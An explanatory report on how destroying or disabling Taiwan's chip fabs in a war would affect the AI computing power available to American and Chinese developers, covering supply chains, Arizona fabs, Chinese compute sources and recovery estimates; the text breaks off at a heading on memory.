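# Destroying Taiwan's chip plants and the balance of AI computing power between the United States and China

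## What is fab denial, and why does it matter for AI?

Fab denial means destroying or disabling Taiwan's chip factories, called fabs (short for fabrication plants), so that China cannot use them. The most important fabs belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs. China claims Taiwan and may one day try to take it by force. Since 2021, American strategists have argued over whether the fabs should be destroyed or disabled if an invasion succeeds.

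The argument about fab denial was at first about deterrence and the world economy. AI became part of it later because Taiwan's plants make most of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run their systems. Fab denial's importance for AI depends on how losing the plants would change the computing power, or compute, available to American and Chinese developers, and the gap between them.

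### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small cores that work in parallel on a few operations, mainly matrix multiplication, which AI systems repeat constantly. Well-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia and its main competitor, AMD, are fabless, meaning they design chips but own no fabs. OpenAI likewise designed its first chip with Broadcom and turned to TSMC to make it.

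A company that loses its fab cannot simply send the same design files to another one. Designers have to qualify their software tools, circuit libraries and engineering skills together with the specifications of a manufacturing process, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

The next stage is fabrication, in which the fab builds up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. It uses lithography machines that print the patterns with light, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of them. According to OECD figures in the same paper, fabrication involves more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of one input can halt output even when all the others are available. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that a leading-edge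 plant costs tens of billions of dollars. Money alone cannot replace one quickly, because its staff also need hard-won know-how to reach a workable yield (the share of chips on a wafer that function).

AI developers can't use a bare processor. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that delivers data fast enough for AI work. Micron in the United States and several Asian firms supply HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a finished AI chip. Other firms test the chips, mount them on boards and build the boards into server racks for data centres.

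Taiwan also plays a large part in these later steps. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. AMD's rival system, Helios, depends on Taiwanese companies for both packaging and servers. A war that stopped the fabs would probably stop much of this work as well, though packaging plants would be idle without processors anyway.

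### New supply and installed stock

A fab turns out new chips. Those already in data centres, the installed stock, go on working whether or not the factory that made them still stands. The arithmetic is simple:

*installed stock next year = installed stock this year − chips retired + new supply*

Fab denial cuts the supply of new chips but leaves the existing stock alone. The cut is delayed because chips that have left the fab and escaped the war zone will still reach their buyers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the verified shutdown of fabs among the ways to stop dangerous AI work, and notes that measures against chip manufacturing offer leverage at an earlier stage of AI development. Measures at that stage also take longer to work, since destroying a fab does not immediately stop any training run.

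The cut still matters because chips do not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts their lifecycle at typically only a few years. The stock has also grown so fast that much of it is recent. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) uses a forecast in which the leading American developer's compute grows 3.4 times a year. Roughly 70% of what the company holds at the end of a year would then have arrived during that year, and if it missed all those deliveries, it would have less than a third of the compute it had planned on. The forecast concerns an invented firm, and a single firm can grow partly by outbidding others, so the figure overstates what would happen to a whole country. But it shows why losing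 new supply can hurt quickly even when existing data centres are undamaged.

### Three outcomes

During or after a war over Taiwan, the fabs could be in one of three conditions. They might still be supplying the United States, because the invasion failed or because whoever controls the island allows exports. They might be producing chips for China, or they might not be producing chips at all.

Denial stops the fabs from working for anyone. Whether that helps the United States depends on what the fabs would otherwise have done. Denial is a loss if they would have kept trading with the United States, a gain if they would have worked for China, and makes no difference if they would have stopped anyway.

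In this example with invented numbers, US-aligned developers (those in the United States and in the partner countries that share its chip supply) hold 100 units of compute and Chinese developers hold 10. Each year the US-aligned group receives 50 new units from Taiwan and 10 from elsewhere. China makes 5 at home and gets none from Taiwan, but could get 20 from captured fabs. The example ignores chip retirements. The compute ratio, the US-aligned stock divided by the Chinese stock, starts at 10. After one year it is as follows.

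| The fabs... | US-aligned stock | Chinese stock | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep trading with the United States | 160 | 15 | 10.7 |
| work for China | 110 | 35 | 3.1 |
| work for nobody | 110 | 15 | 7.3 |

So destroying the plants can either lower the ratio from 10.7 to 7.3 or raise it from 3.1 to 7.3, though the physical result is the same. US-aligned developers hold 110 units whether the fabs supply China or no one. Once China controls the plants and keeps their output, destroying them gives American developers no extra chips, and the only benefit is that China gets fewer.

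The effect of denial therefore depends on the assumed 20 units from captured fabs. If captured fabs could make nothing, China would gain no chips from them, and denial would make no difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* takes roughly this view, arguing that the plants need continued American and allied equipment and support.

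Real events could fall between these categories. The fabs might stand idle for a year and then restart under Chinese control, or they might keep running after a peaceful takeover while investment in new fabs stops. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists the second possibility among the ways an invasion could slow AI. Anyone deciding whether to destroy the plants would have to guess what would otherwise happen to them.

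### Who might put the fabs out of action

The United States might destroy Taiwan's chip plants to keep them out of Chinese hands. Taiwan's government might also destroy them, as might Taiwanese loyalists acting on their own. China might do so if it judged that its rivals had more to lose. The plants might also be destroyed in the fighting without anyone choosing to destroy them.

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American broadcaster CBS that war would destroy the company along with everything else. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese article on whether America or China would destroy TSMC in wartime, cites his remark. It also reports that Taiwan's economics ministry expects the plants to shut down soon after foreign supplies stop and power becomes unreliable, even if no bombs fall.

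Who or what shuts down a fab makes little difference to the immediate supply of chips for computing power. A fab in ruins and a fab that has run out of chemicals both ship none, though they differ in how soon they could restart and so in how long the loss lasts. Responsibility matters a great deal for how governments would respond.

### Where the idea came from

The link between AI and Taiwan's fabs is older than the proposal to destroy them. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) argued that states can control chipmaking more easily than AI research, software or skills. Researchers publish openly, their software tools are free, and more people learn the methods every year, whereas chipmaking involves few companies and large plants that cannot move. Hwang concluded that rivalry over machine learning would largely become rivalry over the supply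 chain for compute. He put Taiwan at the centre of this rivalry because TSMC alone held 59% of the contract chipmaking market in 2016 and American designers such as Nvidia relied on it. He expected states to compete through trade and investment policy, and did not suggest destroying the plants.

Jared McKinney, who teaches strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist, made that suggestion in November 2021 in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought, and that threats of war were therefore losing their force. They proposed making conquest unprofitable instead, through a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" that Washington and Taipei would plan together, with TSMC's plants as the main target. To make the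 threat believable, Taiwan might build a mechanism to destroy the plants automatically if China invaded, while the United States and its allies offered refuge to the engineers who run them. Their precedent was Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany.

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities, and their strategy depended on the United States doing nothing that Beijing would read as an act of war. People often misdescribe their article. Kumar (2026), for example, writes in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource* that a US Army journal advocated bombing the facilities.

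McKinney and Harris had economic harm in mind, and their article never mentions AI. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, and by their figures only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there, so losing TSMC would cripple Chinese industry in the middle of a war. They were comparing destroyed fabs with fabs that keep selling to everyone, including China. On that comparison, the United States and its allies lose too, and the threat works only if Beijing cares enough about its own loss not to invade. The trade site insideHPC made the connection with AI in January 2022, pointing out that Nvidia and AMD were TSMC customers.

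American politicians and officials soon took up the idea for a different reason. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, feared that China would capture working fabs. He told an audience at the Nixon Foundation in November 2022 that this would give China a monopoly over chips like OPEC's over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. He went further in an interview for Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), comparing the situation to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which kept the ships from Germany. He said of the fabs, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." He did not say that a plan existed, and he later insisted that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC.

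Elbridge Colby was blunter. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China were taking over the island, and he had said earlier that the decision was not Taiwan's alone. DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's undersecretary of defense for policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be…* collected these posts when Trump nominated him to a senior Pentagon job. Both men were out of office when they spoke, so their remarks are evidence of how some American strategists think but not proof of government policy.

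Officials in post have tended to describe the same event as a disaster. At Davos in January 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chipmaking capacity would be an "economic apocalypse", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent* reports. There is no contradiction with O'Brien. Bessent was measuring from fabs that keep trading with the United States, and O'Brien from fabs that China has seized. (Bessent's claim that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips is on the high side. The usual estimate is about 90%, and it covers advanced chips of all kinds, phone processors included.)

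AI forecasters and strategists joined the discussion from about 2023, and they too have compared different things. *Transformative AGI by 2043* was about when AGI might arrive anywhere in the world. It counted an invasion of Taiwan as a delay of years because, according to the paper, TSMC made all advanced AI chips at the time. That claim concerns the world's total compute, not whether the United States or China would be ahead.

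Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, argued that control of TSMC could end Chinese developers' shortage of compute and perhaps help them overtake the United States. Their evidence for the shortage was mixed. Huawei had trained one large model with about a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, but another Chinese company, Inspur, had used slightly more than OpenAI. Their scenario assumed that TSMC's engineers would keep working and that foreign supplies would continue.

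By 2025, general works on AI strategy were discussing the subject. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age and names Taiwan as a place where competition for them could turn dangerous. The paper is best known for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and that the expectation of sabotage deters such bids. To address the danger to the chip supply, it recommends making advanced chips domestically.

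Most recently, the United States has come to depend more heavily than China on Taiwan for AI chips, whereas McKinney and Harris had based their threat on China's dependence on TSMC. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese regulators have been weighing a proposal to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. American developers have no comparable plan to do without Taiwan, and Hsiao doubts that new plants in Arizona will make a meaningful difference in time.

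## How much AI chip supply would the United States and its allies have left?

Almost every AI chip that American developers buy passes through Taiwan at some stage. If Taiwan's plants stopped at the start of 2027, very little new supply would arrive in the first year. More would arrive by the third year, mostly from Arizona. The amount would depend more on whether anyone outside Taiwan could finish the chips than on how many fabs Arizona had.

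### How much depends on Taiwan today

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) differ widely. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report on possible crises in the Taiwan Strait puts Taiwan at 62% of world capacity. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives the more usual figure of about 90%. The gap probably arises partly because Bloomberg's figure measures factory capacity in 2024, which presumably includes other companies' lines for phone and PC processors.

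For AI chips alone, the higher figure is more accurate. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that virtually all the advanced chips behind leading AI models came from Taiwan. When asked about GPUs, other AI accelerators and CPUs in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that "all of them are in TSMC".

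Some of that production has moved to the United States. In October 2025 TSMC's Arizona plant produced wafers for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin. But those wafers still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, as pointed out by David Feith, a former White House security official quoted in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026). A Blackwell chip from Arizona would therefore be almost as hard to obtain in a war as one from Taiwan. A reasonable guess is that US-aligned developers depend on Taiwan for about nine-tenths of their AI chip fabrication and nearly all of their packaging.

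### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's one working fab in Phoenix uses N4, a 4-nanometre-class process (the numbers name manufacturing generations, and smaller ones are newer). According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, the fab has run at volume since late 2024 with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, despite earlier worries that American plants could not match Taiwanese quality. But Nvidia's Rubin and most other new AI chips need a newer, 3-nanometre process, so in an emergency Nvidia would have to go back to making Blackwell.

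How many could it make? TSMC does not publish the fab's monthly output. TSMC speaks only of "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the Arizona site as a whole, and its original plan in 2020 was for 20,000. A Blackwell GPU contains two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, and about 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If two-thirds of them work, a wafer yields 20 GPUs:

*20,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 20 GPUs = 4.8 million GPUs a year*

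That is on the scale of Nvidia's entire data-centre business in 2025, though the market has grown a lot since. So even one modest fab could supply the dies for many AI chips if it made nothing else.

TSMC's Arizona plant currently makes many chips that are not for AI. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple says the plant will produce more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres, Apple takes about 14,000 wafers a month, which would be most of the output of a plant of the size TSMC first planned. AMD has also validated server processors there. The plant's wartime output of AI chips would depend on whether Apple gave up its share of production, either voluntarily or because Washington forced it to.

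The next fab, whose building TSMC finished in 2025, will make 3-nanometre chips. TSMC has brought its production date forward twice. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported a move from 2028 to the second half of 2027. By October, TSMC was installing equipment and aiming for the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's account of its October earnings call. The schedule is tight because a plant can need up to a year to qualify its production lines once the tools are in place, as TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) notes. Customers must also qualify their own designs on the new line.

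TSMC promises 2-nanometre production in Arizona only "by the end of the decade", but it could start in late 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that equipment will start arriving at the 2-nanometre fab in September 2027, and installation and qualification would take a year. TSMC was still preparing the site of a fourth fab in July 2026. It broke ground on a fifth on 4 December but gave no production date.

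The full plan is much larger, at $265 billion and 12 facilities. Those facilities would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, but only once every announced fab is complete. Wei told analysts in July that he had no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion. TSMC is also building faster in Taiwan, where it plans 13 fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

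American politicians have set quicker targets. Donald Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029, according to Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Hsiao cites shortages of labour and water as reasons for doubt. The Stimson Center describes a separate goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips at home by the same date. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of capacity "impossible", and construction so far supports that view more than the American targets.

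### Who could finish the chips?

Packaging is a bottleneck even in peacetime. Wei said in July that TSMC's capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The company began early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not said when the plant will open or which chips it will handle. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is also turning the small Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

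Amkor, an American packaging company, will probably be ready sooner. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month later Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for work in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). In September Amkor increased the planned cleanroom space at its Arizona campus from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could hold.

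These serious commitments came after Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. But when Amkor broke ground in October 2025, it expected production to begin in early 2028, so the campus would be unfinished if war came in 2027. Amkor already has plants in South Korea, where it is adding a building for AI packaging at Gwangju, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). Chips made in Arizona might go there for packaging instead of to Taiwan, if Korea's airports stayed open and Amkor could learn the work quickly. Nvidia designs its chips around TSMC's own packaging method, so another company cannot take over the packaging in a few weeks.

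The remaining step is building servers. Taiwanese manufacturers already assemble them in Mexico and are setting up in Texas. Those plants would survive, but many of their parts come from Taiwan. Feith lists printed circuit boards and older types of chip among the things that also need to move off the island. Bloomberg Economics uses the supply-chain term "golden screw" for a component whose absence stops a whole production line, and many parts of an AI server could be one. Still, circuit boards and connectors have more alternative suppliers than leading-edge processors do, and a world with far fewer AI chips would need far fewer servers. Missing parts would probably delay deliveries for months but not limit server production in the long run.

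### Intel, Samsung and Japan

Intel is the only American company that both fabricates and packages leading-edge chips in the United States. It mass-produces chips on its newest process, 18A, in Arizona and packages chips in New Mexico. Its packaging would probably help AI developers before its fabs did. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that EMIB-T, an Intel method for joining dies and memory, was becoming more popular with customers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed this because it would relieve TSMC's own overloaded lines.

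Intel's fabs mostly make Intel's own processors for PCs and servers. These would be of some use, since AI servers need CPUs alongside their AI chips. Making an Nvidia or Google chip on Intel's 18A process would be much harder, because the designers would have to rework the chip. Wei says it takes about five years to choose a new process, test it, prepare capacity and reach volume production. He was answering a question about losing customers to Intel and Samsung, so he had reason to make switching sound hard. A designer that has already run test chips at Intel would need less time. But even if switching took half as long as Wei says, Intel would add few AI chips in the first year.

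Samsung makes advanced processors in South Korea and has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas, which it had planned to open in 2026. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips there. The contract gives Samsung a large outside customer for AI chips made in the United States, which Intel has lacked. But Samsung's yields on the newest processes have trailed TSMC's for years, and most of its capacity is in South Korea. Chips designed for TSMC's process would need the same kind of rework for Samsung's process as for Intel's.

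Japan has less to offer in the near term. TSMC's existing plant there makes older kinds of chip and is adding capacity for camera sensors. TSMC also plans a 3-nanometre fab in Japan. Rapidus, a government-backed start-up, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027, but it has never run a factory at volume. Japan is also close to the fighting in any likely war. Bloomberg Economics thinks China might open with strikes on American bases in the region, which could bring in allies such as Japan that host them.

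Another possible substitute is Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. Terafab would then depend, as most of these substitutes do, on TSMC's process engineers and research, which are concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, where it now employs more than 3,500 people. They can probably keep the N4 line running, but bringing up a new process without colleagues in Taiwan would be harder.

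### Korean memory

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into AI chips. Micron, the American supplier, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, though it planned to get the first wafers from a new Idaho plant in 2027. SK Hynix relies on TSMC to make the logic die at the bottom of each stack of HBM4, the newest generation. Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would therefore hurt the Korean supply too, although older HBM does not need the TSMC die.

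A war could disrupt South Korea's trade and chipmaking. Bloomberg Economics assumes that fighting would cut port capacity in China, Japan, Korea and Southeast Asia, and estimates that South Korea's economy would shrink by 23% in the first year, more than twice its estimate for China. Memory chips are light and valuable enough to export by air. Imports are at greater risk, and Korea relies on them for most of its fuel and many of the materials its fabs use. Fabs need helium, for example, and the Stimson Center reports that the war in Iran has halted production in Qatar, which supplied 34% of the world's helium. Chinese companies supply nearly all gallium and germanium, which are also used in chipmaking, and Beijing has already restricted their export.

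The loss of Taiwan would also remove most of the demand for HBM. If only a fifth as many AI chips were being packaged, they would need only about a fifth as much memory, which Korean plants could supply even if they were running badly. Korean memory would become the limiting factor only if production or transport stopped almost completely, which could happen if China attacked American bases in Korea or if North Korea joined the war. In a war confined to Taiwan and the waters around it, packaging would probably still limit chip supply more than memory would.

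### How long stocks would last

The 87 days of inventory that TSMC reported in July 2026 are not a three-month reserve of chips. The figure is an accounting measure for all the company's products, and its recent rise came mainly from the start of 2-nanometre production. A chipmaker's inventory also includes many half-finished wafers, most of which would be in Taiwan when the war began.

The usable stock would be the chips that have already left Taiwan, including packaged chips held by Nvidia and its rivals, boards at server factories and racks waiting for power. Customers have little reason to hold much unused stock during a shortage. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that the company checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips don't go into storage. A stock of between three weeks' and two months' supply seems plausible. A long military build-up might give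 companies time to ship more chips out of Taiwan, but Bloomberg Economics thinks China could disguise its preparations as exercises and attack with little warning.

### How long recovery would take

Forecasts of recovery time range from about three years to more than a decade, largely because they measure different things. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years is roughly the time needed to build and equip the plants. Wei's estimate of five years is for a customer moving to a new manufacturer in peacetime. He estimates that a wholly new process would take five to seven years to go from research to volume production. The longest guesses, of a decade or more, assume that Taiwan's engineers would be lost along with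 its plants and that the rest of the world would have to relearn what they know.

TSMC's Arizona project is a useful check on all of these estimates. TSMC announced it in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, even with Taiwanese engineers, a process that already worked and no war. The 3-nanometre fab will have taken about two years just to go from a finished building to production. Three years for a complete replacement therefore looks optimistic.

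Some parts of the rebuilding would go faster in a war. Governments could waive the permit and labour rules that Feith blames for delays, and ASML could send the lithography machines meant for TSMC's new Taiwanese fabs to Arizona, Texas or Korea instead. Several plants are also already partly built. A partial supply chain could be making AI chips without Taiwan within two or three years. Matching Taiwan's pre-war volume would probably take five years at best, and closer to ten if few Taiwanese engineers escaped.

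Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain "any meaningful degree of independence" from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Since August 2025, TSMC has moved up the schedule for its 3-nanometre fab, Amkor has enlarged its campus and Nvidia has invested in American packaging. By 2029 American plants will probably be able to turn silicon into finished AI chips without sending anything to Taiwan, which they could not do when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. If that counts as meaningful independence, the forecast was slightly too pessimistic. It still looks right on volume, because most of the supply will come from Taiwan at the end of the decade. Much of the research behind the chips will also come from there.

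### A low and a high estimate

The estimates below assume that war begins in January 2027 and that nothing leaves Taiwan for three years. They give the supply of new AI chips to US-aligned developers as a share of what those developers received in 2026. They are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

In the low case, developers receive about three weeks' worth of chips already outside Taiwan and almost none after that, because nobody can package the wafers made in Arizona or because Korean memory stops arriving. Supply in the first year is about 5%. It reaches about 10% by the third year, when the N4 fab is supplying some Blackwell chips through Amkor's packaging plant, which opened late and is understaffed. The 3-nanometre fab still has trouble operating without help from Taiwan.

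The high case starts with two months' worth of chips in transit, or 17% of a year's supply. Amkor's Korean plants and Intel package enough Arizona wafers to add 8%, for a total of 25% in the first year. By the third year, both Arizona fabs use most of their wafers for AI chips, Amkor's Arizona campus is open, and Samsung's Texas plant contributes. There would be enough wafers to make more chips, but packaging capacity limits supply to about 50%.

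But developers had been counting on growth. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its AI chip revenue would rise by somewhat over 50% a year for five years, and Wei said in July that the outlook had strengthened. If supply would otherwise have grown by 60% a year, the same deliveries would be a much smaller share of what developers had planned on.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| First year, compared with 2026 supply | 5% | 25% |
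| Third year, compared with 2026 supply | 10% | 50% |
| First year, compared with planned supply | 3% | 16% |
| Third year, compared with planned supply | 2% | 12% |

Compared with planned supply, the shortfall is worse in the third year than in the first, because the rebuilt supply grows more slowly than the lost supply would have. If the war began in 2029, first-year supply would be higher, because the 3-nanometre fab and probably Amkor's campus would already be operating.

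## How much AI chip supply would China have left?

If Taiwan's plants stopped, Chinese developers would still get most of their new chips. About two-thirds of the computing power going into Chinese data centres in 2026 comes from chips that Chinese companies make. But the total is small. Huawei, the telecoms company that leads Chinese AI chip design, will produce less than 4% as much computing power this year as Nvidia, according to the research group Epoch AI. A war would also threaten Chinese chipmaking, because its plants depend on foreign machines and parts.

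Analysts measure chip supply in H100-equivalents because Chinese and American chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent.

### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents available by early 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It added up chips from every known source. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same figure by estimating how much compute China's AI models need, although its author says this involved even more guesswork. The breakdown below comes from the first article.

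| Source of compute | H100-equivalents by early 2026 | If Taiwan's fabs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | Most production continues |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Sales end once existing stocks run out |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Smugglers can only divert chips that already exist |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Rented chips keep running, but few new ones arrive |

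Legal purchases are so low because of American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China, so Nvidia has designed weaker models to comply with the rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of one of these, the H20, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though that figure understates how well the H20 runs AI models, because the chip has fast memory.

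In January 2026 Washington began considering licences for the H200, a much stronger chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of these and related products in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

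About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval in November. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would more than double the compute that China has bought legally. The number may be too high, because at roughly $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's sales to China that quarter. Both figures could be right if most of the chips still belong to sellers. However many there are, they are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could take them in a war even if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed.

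Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, 480,000 of them in that year. Its 90% range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods. It scaled up the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by court cases and press investigations, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. It also multiplied the number of chip dealers in China by the amount each might sell. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

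No comparable total exists for 2026 yet, but smuggling has continued despite several large prosecutions. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Customs officers stopped 56 of the servers and the other 74 reached China, according to the Institute for the Study of War. If those 74 held the usual eight chips each, about 600 chips got through, well under 1% of what Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2025. Larger flows can show up in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

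Rented computing is the largest and least certain source in ChinaTalk's estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the worldwide supply of American AI chips for rent at about 9 million H100-equivalents, so the range is a plausible share of the market. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

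The US government tightened its rules on this business in November. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need extra licences (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). It is unclear how much renting the rules will prevent, but with users identified, Washington should know whom to cut off if war comes.

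### The stockpile of foreign parts

Many of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese contain important foreign parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite export controls, as reported in The Decoder. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. In a teardown, Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, turned out to contain a TSMC processor and Korean memory.

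Epoch AI calculates that Huawei began 2026 with enough stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 280,000 more 910C chips and will use all of it during the year. The stockpile would have protected Huawei from much of the loss if Taiwan's fabs had stopped in 2024, but it would make little difference if they stopped in 2027.

### From design to working processor

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese AI chips. Its competitors include Alibaba, Baidu and the specialist Cambricon. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, while JP Morgan expects it to make 300,000 to 350,000, according to 3DTested. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of about a quarter of an H100 per chip, even Cambricon's target would add only about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Any Chinese designer that still relied on TSMC would lose its supply if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

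Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors. Export controls prevent it from buying ASML's best lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, whose longer wavelength cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits each pattern into several simpler ones and prints them over one another, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

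Errors reduce the yield. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, larger dies are more likely to contain one:

*yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)*

Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a 665-square-millimetre die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, would have a yield of about 18%, and a 400-square-millimetre die about 35%. The higher yield probably explains why Huawei switched to dies of about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. These estimates are also close to the 20% to 40% yield that ChoZan's *China AI Chips* reports for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, though ChoZan, a consultancy, does not show where the figure comes from.

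Even with poor yields, SMIC has enough capacity to make many more AI processors. In a forecast that it called conservative, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 35% about 50 of them work. The Ascend 950 needs two, so each wafer supplies 25 chips:

*60,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 25 chips = 18 million chips a year*

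Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, far fewer than SMIC's total capacity would allow. Phones and other products take much of that capacity, and some chips fail during packaging, but the gap is too large for either to explain, so something else is also limiting Huawei's production.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

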